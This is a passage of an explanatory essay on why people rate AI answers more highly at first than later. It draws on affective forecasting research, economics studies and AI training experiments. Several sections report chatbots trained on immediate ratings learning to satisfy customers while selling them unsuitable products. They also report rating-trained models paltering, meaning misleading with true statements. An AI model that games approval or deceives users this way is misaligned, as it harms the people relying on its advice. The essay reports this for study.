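A safer design would keep the task the same and vary how easily users can check the answer. In the simulated television shop, for example, researchers could give half the customers the table of product features. They would also have to record which customers opened it, because a user who could check an answer but doesn't is in much the same position as one who can't.

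Tasks without a right answer are also rarer than they seem. Even an angry message to a friend, which is mostly a matter of taste, can accuse him of something he didn't do.

### Varying warmth and correctness separately

The designs so far provide little evidence about users who rate an answer highly because they enjoyed reading it. To study them, researchers can write four versions of an answer to one question (warm and right, plain and right, warm and wrong, and plain and wrong) and show each user one version at random.

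Comparing warm with plain answers of equal accuracy shows how much warmth adds to the immediate rating. If researchers also ask users how likely the answer is to be right, they can estimate how much of this effect comes from greater confidence in the answer. Suppose warmth adds 0.4 points to the rating and eight percentage points to users' confidence. If users expect a right answer to be worth 2.5 points more than a wrong one, the extra confidence accounts for 0.08 × 2.5 = 0.2 points, or half the effect. The other half is probably the pleasure users feel at the time.

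To test whether users can verify answers, researchers can have them rate right and wrong answers that are equally warm. If both get the same rating, users either couldn't tell the difference or didn't care about it. Telling users which answers were wrong and having them rate again would show which, because users who care will lower their ratings of the wrong answers.

The answers are hard to write because tone and accuracy can easily change together. A warm reply tends to be longer and to soften its warnings, and a warning such as "you may want to check this with an accountant" is information as well as tone. In Naveed and Fain (2026), *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the most agreeable assistant was also by far the least accurate when users pushed back. A difference in ratings between such assistants can't be attributed to tone or accuracy alone.

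### Revealing the truth in real use

People in an experiment may care less about a tax answer than someone who is about to file a return, so the last design uses real conversations. With users' consent, researchers draw a random sample of answers that contain a checkable claim, and experts check them without seeing the ratings. Half of the users, chosen at random, learn the experts' verdict soon after their first rating, and the rest learn it only after their second.

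The experts' verdicts give q, the true share of right answers. The difference between the two groups' second ratings estimates the correctness part of the drop in ratings for people with something at stake. Before the second group hears the verdict, the researchers can also ask its members whether they think the answer was right. Their replies give the discovery rate, which ordinary records don't include.

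The average effect of a reveal can be zero even when users cannot tell which answers are wrong. Suppose 90% of the answers are right and users give each answer exactly a 90% chance of being right. In the worked example, a reveal would then raise the rating of a right answer from 4.25 to 4.5 and lower that of a wrong answer from 4.25 to 2. Averaged over all answers, these changes cancel. Researchers should therefore report results for right and wrong answers separately. They may also want to oversample answers that look doubtful, so that they have enough errors to study, and correct for this in the averages.

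The design assumes that the experts are right and that the users who take part resemble those who don't. The randomised comparison can ethically cover only errors for which a delay in telling users does little harm, because a researcher who knows that someone is about to take a dangerous dose of medicine has to say so immediately.

### Two precedents from economics

Economists have already run studies that come close to isolating each source in ordinary shopping.

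Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied people who ordered cold-weather items from a catalogue and could send them back. *Projection bias* is the tendency to expect one's future tastes to be too much like one's present ones. In the simple model that Bushong gives, the predicted value of a coat is

(1 − α) × its true later value + α × its value right now

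where α is 0 for someone without the bias and 1 for someone who can't imagine feeling any different. Suppose a coat is worth $100 to a customer on an ordinary winter day but feels worth $160 on a freezing one. With an α of 0.5, she predicts on the freezing day that it will be worth $130 to her. She orders it for $120, the weather turns milder, and she sends it back.

So colder weather on the day of the order should lead to more returns. Conlin and colleagues estimated that a drop of 30°F, about 17°C, raised the probability of a return by 3.95 percent. The weather doesn't affect how much a catalogue tells customers about the stitching, so hidden defects can't easily explain this result. A return is also a good stand-in for a lower later rating, because the customer has reversed her earlier judgement.

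This case still does not isolate mispredicted feelings, because a customer who orders a coat on a freezing day may expect a colder winter than she gets. That is an error about the world, and she could make it even if she predicted correctly how much she would value the coat at any given temperature.

In *Controlling the Weather*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Joe and Uri (2016) argued that most studies of this kind don't remove the effect of the seasons, and used coat returns as their example. Many studies compare days within the same month, but the average temperature in Philadelphia rises by 11°F over the course of March. To illustrate the problem, they showed that cold days in Philadelphia predict short days in Bangkok, even after the usual corrections for month or week. The link disappeared when they controlled for the historical average temperature on each date.

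In a larger study, *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* (2012), Busse, Pope and colleagues used more than forty million vehicle transactions and found that purchases of convertibles depended heavily on the weather that day. One of the researchers, Devin Pope, later repeated the convertible analysis with the stricter control, and the result held. This supports the idea that present conditions sway purchases. The catalogue returns are better evidence of later regret, because a purchase alone doesn't show whether the buyer regretted it.

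Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, instead changed what people knew. They gave 1,533 Americans $10 each to spend on light bulbs. Participants chose between one energy-saving bulb and four traditional ones at 15 price differences. They then read two screens of information and made the 15 choices again. One of the 30 choices, picked at random, was carried out.

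Some participants learned that eight years of light costs $56 with traditional bulbs and $16 with energy-saving bulbs. A control group read about sales trends and the number of bulbs in American buildings. The cost information raised the amount people would pay for the energy-saving bulb by $2.30 on average, a large change since they had initially valued it at $2.90 more than the traditional ones. At normal prices, its market share rose by 12 percentage points, to about 77%.

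This closely resembles an immediate reveal. Only minutes passed between the two sets of choices, so changing tastes can hardly explain the difference. The researchers also let some participants skip the first set, and their second-set choices were practically identical to those of participants who had made both. The first choices apparently didn't influence the second, which is encouraging for any study that asks people to rate the same thing twice.

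Allcott and Taubinsky could treat the $2.30 as a measure of people's mistakes only by assuming that the information was a "pure nudge", which fully informs people and affects them in no other way. They called this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. For example, participants might guess what the researchers want and respond accordingly. To test for this, they also told some participants that energy-saving bulbs contain mercury and take longer to warm up. The effect was statistically indistinguishable from the effect without these drawbacks. A study of AI ratings could run a similar test by including some praise for the assistant when revealing its wrong answers.

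Allcott and Taubinsky gave information to shoppers in a real store and found no significant effect on purchases. They could rule out a rise in market share much larger than five percentage points. Shoppers in the control group may already have seen similar information on display, or the message may have had less effect in a busy store. Likewise, a reveal that sharply lowers ratings in an online experiment could have much less effect on someone who reads it between meetings.

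The light-bulb study and the catalogue study each measured roughly half of the formula. The first doesn't show whether people liked their new bulbs six months later, and the second didn't randomise the information people received.

### What else can change a later rating

A later rating can also fall for reasons that have little to do with either explanation. One is *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result adds no information about how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although they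 knew the odds in both versions. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success.

The students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation cases with 692 people who each saw only one version. The effect was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and it appeared even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count. If an effect of 0.77 standard deviations carried over to AI ratings with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, bad luck would lower a sound answer's rating by about 0.85 points, more than the gap in the worked example.

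*Hindsight bias* affects what people think they could have predicted. In a 1975 experiment, reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Across several stories, learning of an outcome raised its judged probability by 10.8 percentage points on average, even when the reported outcome was false. Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the result, but they couldn't fully ignore it.

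Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Researchers should still ask users how sure they are before they learn whether the answer was right, since asking takes little effort. A user who has just discovered an error may sincerely remember having had doubts, which would make her overconfidence look smaller than it was.

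Users who rate an answer a month later may remember only that it was long. Researchers can show them the answer again, but they should do so in every group, since some users will spot an error on a second reading. To measure whether users have become stricter, researchers can have them rate the same few sample answers both times. If the ratings of these samples fall by 0.2 points, about 0.2 points of the rating gap probably comes from stricter standards.

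The users who respond to a follow-up may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 80% of users would later give a 4.5 and the other 20%, whose advice went wrong, would give a 2. The true average is 4. If 30% of the satisfied users and 60% of the unhappy ones reply, the replies average only 3.67, a difference as large as many of the effects researchers hope to find.

In a two-week trial by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, a browser extension asked users for a second rating when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Of 182 conversations, 71 had a follow-up. Asking at that point is a sensible way to reach people when they have something to report, but it misses advice that users ignored and errors that produced no visible event. Participants said they changed their trust ratings because they had checked sources or revisited their options,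 not just because time had passed. That fits the explanation that people first rate answers they cannot check, but the trial did not randomise who was shown whether an answer was correct, so this evidence relies on participants' own accounts.

### Wrong answers and unlucky ones

Because of outcome bias, researchers need to decide exactly what a reveal should tell people. Suppose an assistant recommends a train connection that leaves 40 minutes to spare and that 95% of passengers make. A signal failure delays the first train by an hour, and the user misses her connection. The advice was sound, but a message that says only "this plan failed" would make it look wrong.

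| | User makes the connection | User misses the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice: 40 minutes to change | The usual result | Signal failure |
| Unsound advice: 4 minutes to change | The second train was late too | The usual result |

A study that judges answers by their results will count sound travel advice as wrong if a signal failure delays the train, and risky advice to make a four-minute change as right if the passenger happens to catch the connection. It will also count unsound tax advice to a designer as right if nobody audits the claim. To avoid these errors, experts should judge whether each answer was sound given what the assistant could have known at the time, and researchers should tell participants that verdict separately from the result.

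Users are not always irrational when they judge advice by its result. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is legitimate evidence when the judge doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew. Say the passenger was 90% sure that her advice was sound, and that sound connections fail 5% of the time and unsound ones 50%. After a missed train, she should put the chance that the advice was sound at

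(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 47%

A traveler who misses a train connection the AI recommended has good reason to lower her rating of the advice if she doesn't know how risky the connection was. Once an expert tells her that 95% of passengers make it, the missed train is no longer evidence against the advice, and any remaining drop in her rating of its quality looks like outcome bias. She may still be unhappy about missing the train, so a study should ask separately about the quality of the advice and her satisfaction with the result.

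Luck matters less when researchers have ratings from many users. If a thousand people follow the same advice to allow 40 minutes, about 950 make the train, and the average rating reflects this. Hindsight feedback can therefore work reasonably well even if individual raters confuse bad luck with bad advice. But averaging doesn't help when people who follow unsound advice usually suffer no bad consequences.

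To separate bad luck from affective misprediction within the part of the rating drop that comes from feelings, researchers can also ask people to forecast how they would rate the advice if it was sound but they missed the train anyway. A passenger who forecasts a 3 and gives a 3 after missing the train has predicted her feelings accurately.

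## Psychological research on predicting one's own feelings

Psychologists have collected forecasts like the train passenger's for decades. In a typical study of *affective forecasting*, people predict how they will feel after an event, and researchers compare these predictions with how people feel afterwards. Wilson and Gilbert (2003) report in *Affective Forecasting* that by far the most common error is expecting events to affect us more strongly, or for longer, than they do. They call this the *impact bias*.

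This research gives less support than it appears to for the idea that users overrate AI help because they mispredict their feelings. The main reason is that people exaggerate their future misery as well as their future pleasure.

### Breakups, tenure and a lost election

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked people how happy they would be in general, on a scale from 1 to 7, after a good or bad event. The first study covered romance among 571 students, and the second covered decisions on whether to give junior professors at American universities tenure, a permanent post. In the third, voters leaving a Texas polling station in 1994 predicted their happiness a month after the election of a new governor.

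| Event | Good outcome: forecast | Good outcome: actual | Bad outcome: forecast | Bad outcome: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or ending a relationship | 5.79 | 5.91 | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Winning or losing tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Candidate winning or losing, one month later | 4.90 | 4.40 | 4.07 | 5.33 |

People who imagined the bad outcome expected to be much less happy than people who had experienced it actually were. Students whose relationships had recently ended were about as happy as students who had never been through a breakup. Forecasts of good outcomes were much more accurate. Only the professors clearly overestimated how happy a good outcome would make them, but their forecasts for six to ten years after the decision were accurate. Across the three studies, the effect size (a correlation, where 0 means no bias) was about 0.4 for bad outcomes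 and at most 0.12 for good ones.

The samples have weaknesses. Only seven of the professors who replied had lost a tenure decision in the previous five years. In the first two studies, one group made forecasts and another reported their feelings, so those who had been through a breakup may have been people who took breakups lightly. The election study avoided that problem by following the same voters throughout, but the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57 by telephone.

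### Why people exaggerate

One cause is *focalism*, which means thinking only about the event being imagined and forgetting how much else will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert describe college football fans who predicted, two months before a game, that a win would make them happier for days. Their team won, but by the next day they were no happier than usual. Other fans predicted a smaller effect after filling in an hour-by-hour diary of what they would be doing on a day after the game, which reminded them that they would also have classes and meals.

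People also underestimate their ability to recover from bad news. Gilbert and colleagues compare the mind's habit of explaining away bad news to an immune system, and they call the failure to anticipate it *immune neglect*. In one experiment, they told students that they had the least impressive of three personality types. Some students heard that a computer program had classified them, and others heard that two experienced clinicians had agreed on the classification. Among students with a high opinion of themselves, those classified by the computer, whose verdict was easier to dismiss, averaged 5.31 for happiness five minutes later, against 3.80 for those classified by the clinicians. Students who only imagined the verdict did not expect to feel happier if it came from a computer. Some of these groups had just five members, so the overall pattern is more informative than the exact averages.

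The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists the *region-beta paradox*, in which intense feelings fade faster than mild ones. If this applied to AI help, a user might get over a serious mistake sooner than a small irritation, perhaps because only the mistake prompts her to act.

### Picturing the wrong event

Focalism and immune neglect can occur even when people know what will happen. The football fans, for example, knew what winning meant. Wilson and Gilbert separate these errors from *misconstrual*, in which a person imagines the wrong event. Their example is a woman who predicts her feelings about the birth of her first child while picturing an easy delivery and a quiet period with the baby. She then has 24 hours of painful labour, a Caesarean section and a visit from in-laws with video cameras. She may have been right about how the easy birth would have felt.

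Psychologists call the designer's mistake about her tax bill misconstrual. Gilbert and colleagues raise it as an objection to their own study of breakups. Students who imagined a breakup may have pictured someone leaving them, while many of the students who had been through one had done the leaving. That would make the forecasts too gloomy even if every student knew exactly how each kind of breakup feels.

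But misconstrual includes more than failing to notice a wrong answer. Wilson and Gilbert describe a study by Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance in which women read about a job interview with three sexually harassing questions. Of these women, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one question, and 28% said they would confront the interviewer or leave. When other women were asked the same questions in what they believed was a real interview, all of them answered every question. The women who imagined the interview mostly expected to feel angry, but those who went through it mostly felt afraid.

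The first group knew the exact wording of the questions but failed to picture how confusing and intimidating the room would be. Checking facts would not have revealed this. The error belongs to the feeling part of the formula for the rating gap, because it isn't about whether an answer was right. A user who asks for help with a difficult conversation could make the same mistake even with an accurate script.

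Wilson and Gilbert argue that misconstrual can't explain the impact bias because it can push a forecast either way. The expectant mother could just as easily have dreaded a Caesarean and had an easy birth. This argument is reasonable for births, but training on ratings favours AI answers that look better than they are, as Lang and colleagues showed mathematically, and no similar process selects births for looking easier than they are. Users can still distrust correct answers. But if an assistant has learned from people who couldn't check its work, there is good reason to expect users to overrate its answers more often than they underrate them.

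### Expected regret and the direction of the error

People also overestimate regret, the feeling most people would associate with bad advice. *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004) reports four studies of near misses. Students overestimated how much more regret they would feel after nearly winning a contest than after clearly losing it. Subway riders made the same mistake about missing a train narrowly rather than by a wide margin, and they also overestimated how much more they would blame themselves for the narrow miss. The researchers suggest this happens because people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise.

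A rider on the platform knows that the train has gone, so overestimating her regret is almost purely an error in predicting feelings. But this error is in the wrong direction to explain why immediate ratings are too high. A user who overestimates how much she will regret bad advice also expects to rate it lower than she eventually will, which makes her immediate rating too low.

As in the earlier worked example, the errors about right and wrong answers pull in opposite directions, and which one wins depends on how many answers are right. To see how, treat the tenure figures as if they were ratings of AI answers, with good news standing for a right answer. The professors overestimated the good outcome by 0.66 points and were too pessimistic about the bad one by 1.29. If q is the share of right answers, the feeling part of the rating gap is

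q × 0.66 − (1 − q) × 1.29

The feeling part is 0.47 for an assistant that is right 90% of the time and −0.12 for one that is right 60% of the time. The two errors cancel at about 66% accuracy. With the figures for relationships, where people slightly underestimated how good they would feel after the good outcome, the feeling part is negative at every level of accuracy.

Exaggerated feelings best explain a positive gap when the assistant is usually right. Overconfidence about correctness produces a larger gap when more answers are wrong, because the same level of trust is then a bigger mistake. Comparing two assistants that differ in accuracy could separate the two explanations, provided users eventually discover every error. If users know how often each assistant is right and only the impact bias is at work, the less accurate assistant should have the smaller gap. It should have the larger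 gap if users instead trust both assistants equally and predict their feelings well.

Some experiments don't fit the usual pattern of exaggeration. Sevdalis and Harvey (2007), in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, found that people overpredicted their regret after an unexpected failure in a negotiation. But students who received higher marks than expected had overpredicted their joy and marginally underpredicted their regret. The Happier Lives Institute also lists *future anhedonia*, the belief that feelings will be weaker in the future than they are now, which could lead people to predict too little pleasure.

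Projection bias, which may explain the returned winter coats, is a well-supported error that could make immediate ratings in particular too high. In an experiment that Wilson and Gilbert describe, museum visitors took a trivia quiz and could choose either a candy bar or the quiz answers as payment. Of those who chose before the quiz, 79% wanted the candy, compared with 40% of those who chose afterwards, when the quiz had made them curious. Of those asked beforehand to predict what they would want afterwards, 62% predicted the candy, so visitors underestimated how much the quiz would change their preference.

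A user who rates an answer while still enjoying it may make the same error and expect to like it as much next month. If she is irritated when she rates it, she may expect to like it less than she later will. Whether this error raises ratings overall depends on how users usually feel at the end of a conversation.

### The dispute over the question

In the studies of breakups, tenure and the election, people imagined an event and then predicted how happy they would be "in general". Later, different people, or the same people after a month, were asked how happy they were in general, with no mention of the event. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued that this difference creates much of the prediction error, because someone who has just imagined losing an election is likely to take the question to mean "how will you feel about losing?"

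In a study of the 2008 American presidential election, 394 students with a preferred candidate predicted three weeks beforehand how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. A few days after he won, half of them rated how happy they were in general, and the others rated how happy they were about his victory. John McCain's supporters who answered the general question were happier than they had predicted by 1.44 standard deviations. McCain's supporters who answered the question about Obama's victory were almost exactly as unhappy as they had predicted, with a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. Obama's supporters had overestimated their general happiness, but they were slightly happier about the victory than they had expected.

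In a separate study, students answered the general question about a future election and then said what they thought it meant. Between 75% and 81%, depending on the wording of the options, thought it was about the result rather than their overall mood.

Levine and colleagues then combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. The table gives the average overestimate of emotional intensity in standard deviations.

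| What people reported later | Asked immediately after the event | Asked after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the 0.80 estimate differed clearly from zero. Wilson and Gilbert had already answered an early form of this objection in 2003, pointing out that the bias also appears when researchers remind people of the event and when only ten minutes separate the forecast from the feeling. They also cited behavioural evidence from a simulated dating game, in which people who imagined losing asked for a larger dose of a supposedly mood-lifting herbal drug than people who had lost.

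*The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) disputed the new analysis by Levine and colleagues, arguing that it left out many contrary studies, miscoded others, used a faulty classification and merged experimental conditions designed to have opposite effects. Levine, Lench and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern held after they made the exclusions and recodings their critics had proposed.

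Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a forecasting error. If a fan wants to know whether a win will make his week happier, his general mood is the right thing to measure, and he does overestimate it. But a user who later rates an AI answer has that answer in front of her, or at least in mind, and gives her opinion of it rather than reporting her general mood. The relevant figure in the table is therefore 0.37, for feelings about the event after a delay.

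This cell also has little evidence behind it. Five of its seven studies found overestimates between 0.58 and 0.80, and in the other two people underestimated their feelings. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −0.04 to 0.78. If the average carried over to AI ratings with a standard deviation of 1.1, users would overestimate their feelings by about 0.41 points. If they did so equally for right and wrong answers, the feeling part would be 0.33 points for an assistant that is right 90% of the time, but only 0.08 for one that is right 60% of the time.

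### Students who were wrong about their grades

Another study by Levine and colleagues comes close to separating the two explanations of the rating gap. Two weeks before a midterm exam, psychology students said what grade they expected. One group of 87 also predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would be if their grade was lower than expected, as expected or higher than expected. They rated their feelings about the real grade within a week of receiving it.

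The students greatly overestimated their grades. Across the whole study, 60% expected a grade in the A range and 18% got one. But they predicted their reactions to their grades well. Students who got a lower grade than expected had predicted a happiness of 4.34 for that outcome and reported 4.04. Those who got the grade they expected had predicted 6.42 and reported 6.33.

The 87 students forecast an average happiness of 7.13 for the grade they expected. Their average forecast for the grade they got was 4.89, weighted by how many students had each of the three outcomes, and their average happiness when it arrived was 4.69. Assuming the students treated the expected grade as certain, their happiness fell 2.44 points short of their forecast. As a rough split, being wrong about the grade accounts for 2.24 of those points, and mispredicting their feelings for only 0.20.

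The assumption of certainty is too strong, since most students know an exam can go badly. If they had allowed a 30% chance of a lower grade, their overall forecast would have been about 6.22, and the error about the grade would account for 1.33 points, still more than six times the error about feelings.

Students find out their grades, whereas users may never learn that an answer was wrong. The study also covers only one exam, taken by people with years of experience being graded. A first-time user of an AI financial adviser has no comparable practice predicting how she will react.

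Accurate averages can also hide large individual errors. If one student predicts a 4 and feels an 8 while another predicts an 8 and feels a 4, their average forecast is perfect. Researchers also measure *relative accuracy*, or whether the people who expect to be happiest turn out to be happiest. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 16 studies, cited by Levine and colleagues, Mathieu and Gosling found an average correlation of 0.28 between predicted and experienced emotion, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between people.

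Correlations for feelings about specific events varied widely. The correlation was 0.89 for Obama's victory, but including supporters of both candidates probably raised it, because a student's preferred candidate alone would predict much of the answer. In the exam study it was 0.31. Levine and colleagues suggest that this was because "lower than expected" covered everything from a slightly worse grade to a fail. This would be another case of misconstrual, caused by the researchers' vague question.

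Relative accuracy matters for training because a preference model learns which answers people rate above others. But the correlation of 0.28 was calculated across different people, not across one person's feelings about many answers. A user could predict poorly how happy she will be compared with her neighbour and still know which of two itineraries she will prefer.

### From happiness to ratings of AI answers

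A person's mood and her opinion of an answer can also move in opposite directions. Gilbert and colleagues found a hint of this in another experiment, in which women read a news story about a baby who died when a playpen collapsed. Readers were less upset when the parents and babysitter had been careless than when they had done everything right, possibly because the first version gave readers someone to blame. A user who has followed bad advice could likewise feel better by blaming the assistant, so that her mood recovers while her rating of the answer falls.

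The Texas election study included a measure closer to a rating. Before the vote, opponents of George Bush rated how good a governor he would be at 2.93 out of 7, and predicted they would rate him the same a month after he won. A month after his victory, they rated him 3.60. He hadn't taken office yet, so his record as governor can't explain the change. Gilbert and colleagues think people warmed to a governor they were stuck with. Someone who has acted on an assistant's advice and can't undo it might likewise warm to the advice and rate it higher later than at first.

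Research on comparisons may apply more directly, since many preference models learn from raters who choose between two answers. Wilson and Gilbert describe students who predicted how happy they would be in various university houses shortly before a lottery assigned them to one. On average, they expected their happiness to be 5.96 out of 7 in the desirable houses and 3.43 in the undesirable ones. A year later, the averages were 5.45 and 5.37. The students had focused on differences between the houses, such as location, and neglected what would be the same in all of them, such as their roommates. Raters who compare two AI answers side by side could similarly favour the one with the nicer layout, even though they would not care about the layout a month later.

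The closest evidence on conversations with chatbots comes from *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 334 people discussed three topics with a chatbot, for about five minutes each, and rated their happiness from 0 to 100 after each conversation. Another 193 people wrote journal entries instead. On nine of the twelve topics, people who talked to the chatbot were happier afterwards than those who wrote journal entries, and the difference was largest for the most negative topics, such as guilt and depression.

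Heffner and colleagues explain the improvement partly by "sentiment prediction errors". In their model, the expected sentiment of a user's first message is the neutral midpoint of a scale from very negative to very positive, and the expected sentiment of later messages is the emotional tone of the first. Despite the name, these errors don't measure affective forecasting, because the expectations aren't users' own forecasts. Someone who starts gloomy and writes more cheerfully as the conversation goes on has positive prediction errors, whatever she expected.

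The experiment by Heffner and colleagues suggests that people often finish conversations with a chatbot in a better mood than they would otherwise be in. If that mood fades, people who project it into the future will rate the chatbot too highly right after the conversation. The experiment can't show whether people mispredict their feelings in this way. It also measured happiness straight after each conversation, so finding out whether the mood fades would take trials that follow users for weeks.

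## Experiments that hide or reveal whether the answer was right

Researchers can choose when a buyer learns whether a claim that a television has 8K resolution is true. They can't do this with a conversation about guilt, because nobody can tell the user whether it reached the right answer. Using televisions lets researchers change what people know about an answer within minutes, while people's feelings about televisions stay much the same.

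Experiments that hide or reveal whether the answer was right strongly support the explanation that people overrate AI answers because they can't check them. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that people mispredict their feelings, because the researchers didn't ask participants to forecast their feelings and mostly chose tasks in which feelings hardly mattered.

### Training a chatbot on simulated outcomes

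The simulated shop that Liang and colleagues built comes closest to isolating the part of the rating gap due to correctness. They first used it to train chatbots. As in the television example, the customer has one absolute requirement and only the chatbot can see the products' features. In each round, the customer is offered three products from one of ten categories, asks questions, and then buys something or leaves.

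A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It compared conversations from two shops and picked the one with the better service. The researchers used 10,000 of these choices for each kind of advice to train smaller models as the shop's chatbot.

For one version of the chatbot, the simulated customer compared the shops right after the conversations. For the other, the customer decided what to buy, a model simulated the outcome (such as whether the television really had 8K resolution), and then the customer compared the shops. Liang and colleagues call this *hindsight simulation*, and it spares real people from bad purchases. The simulated outcome can be inaccurate, but it doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

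To measure how well the chatbots served customers, the researchers used a score they call true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product misses the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable option costs $800 scores 0.8.

The table shows the results for one of the small models, with satisfaction converted to a 1-to-5 scale. The researchers trained this model in two ways. In PPO, the chatbot keeps writing new answers for a preference model to score. In DPO, it learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons.

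| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 4.94 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 3.82 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 4.90 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 3.70 | 0.18 |

After PPO training on immediate feedback, the simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but at least 71% of them had bought a product that missed their requirement. That minimum follows from the average score of −0.71, because no other outcome scores below zero. Hindsight simulation also worked when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, though utility after PPO was then slightly lower, at 0.12.

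The researchers found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Training in the shop also affected how another small model handled unrelated questions. Its accuracy on one test of spotting made-up answers fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback, but was 58% after training with hindsight.

An assistant can also please a customer with true statements that mislead. In a marketplace test, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on ratings increased the share of answers with a perfect score by 48%, to more than 80%. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including *paltering*, which is saying literally true things that create a false impression. A buyer who checked each sentence of such an answer would find no error.

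### How much hindsight is enough

Liang and colleagues also proved a result about how far into the future a rater needs to see. Suppose each period after the conversation brings the user a reward between r_min and r_max, and that each period counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. If a rater sees N periods of consequences, everything she hasn't seen can change her comparison of two answers by at most

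γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 if she sees none of the later periods, 3.1 if she sees ten and 0.05 if she sees fifty. By showing her more periods, the developer can therefore bring her choices as close as they like to those of someone who sees every consequence. But the horizon has to be long enough to include the consequences that matter. A simulation that stopped after six months would miss the letter the designer received from the tax office after eight months.

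The proof assumes that the user's preferences don't change. It also assumes that her choices reflect the rewards she actually received, so it doesn't cover harm she experiences without recognising it.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks and wants the cheapest one. Two models have such racks, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight tells her that only the $950 model meets her requirement, so she buys it. The simulated outcome covers only the product she bought, which does have adjustable racks, so she would be satisfied despite overpaying by $180.

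Hindsight feedback can therefore miss errors like the laptop's unnecessary new motherboard. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that revealed everything about every option, which a real shopper would rarely learn.

### Two hundred shoppers

Simulated customers have no feelings to mispredict, so the more important evidence comes from real people. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Half shopped with a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half with one trained with hindsight. The researchers gave each person a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and let them ask about that feature and the price before deciding whether to buy.

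Participants then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, while people who had bought nothing received no new information. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
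| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A company that collected only the first ratings would have thought the two chatbots were equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with how well customers had done.

The study's rating gap of 1.09 almost certainly reflects the main change between the two ratings, which was that buyers learned whether they had got what they asked for. The whole study took a median of four minutes and 54 seconds, so there was no time for a good mood to fade or for people to try a better assistant. Personal taste hardly mattered either, because the researchers had told participants what to want, so nobody had to predict how much they would enjoy, for example, watching films in 8K.

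Users of the other chatbot also rated it twice and received a reveal if they had bought something, but their average rating barely moved. So asking people to rate again doesn't seem to lower ratings by itself. With 100 people per chatbot, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the chatbots' second ratings runs from about 0.7 to 1.4 points.

Some of the drop may still come from annoyance at having been misled, which could fade within a day. The average also includes people who bought nothing, who had no new reason to change their rating. If their ratings stayed the same, buyers' average rating must have fallen by more than 1.09.

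The study has a larger limitation as a test of mispredicted feelings. Liang and colleagues didn't ask buyers before the reveal how they would rate the chatbot if the product turned out to be wrong. More fundamentally, buyers had little chance to mispredict their feelings. Someone who buys an 8K television for her own living room may know that it has 8K resolution but wrongly expect to still notice the difference in a month. Revealing the resolution wouldn't change her rating, because she already knew about it.

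The formal model has the same limitation, because in it the user's forecast can be wrong only if her beliefs about the world are wrong. The researchers checked whether their simulated customers resembled real ones in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people. In every scenario, the majority preferred the same shop as the language model. This is good evidence that a language model can match most people's choices when they are assigned a requirement, but it doesn't show that it can predict how a person will later feel about her own purchase.

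### Raters who could check

The shoppers had no product table to consult. In an earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested people who could check answers but had little time to do so.

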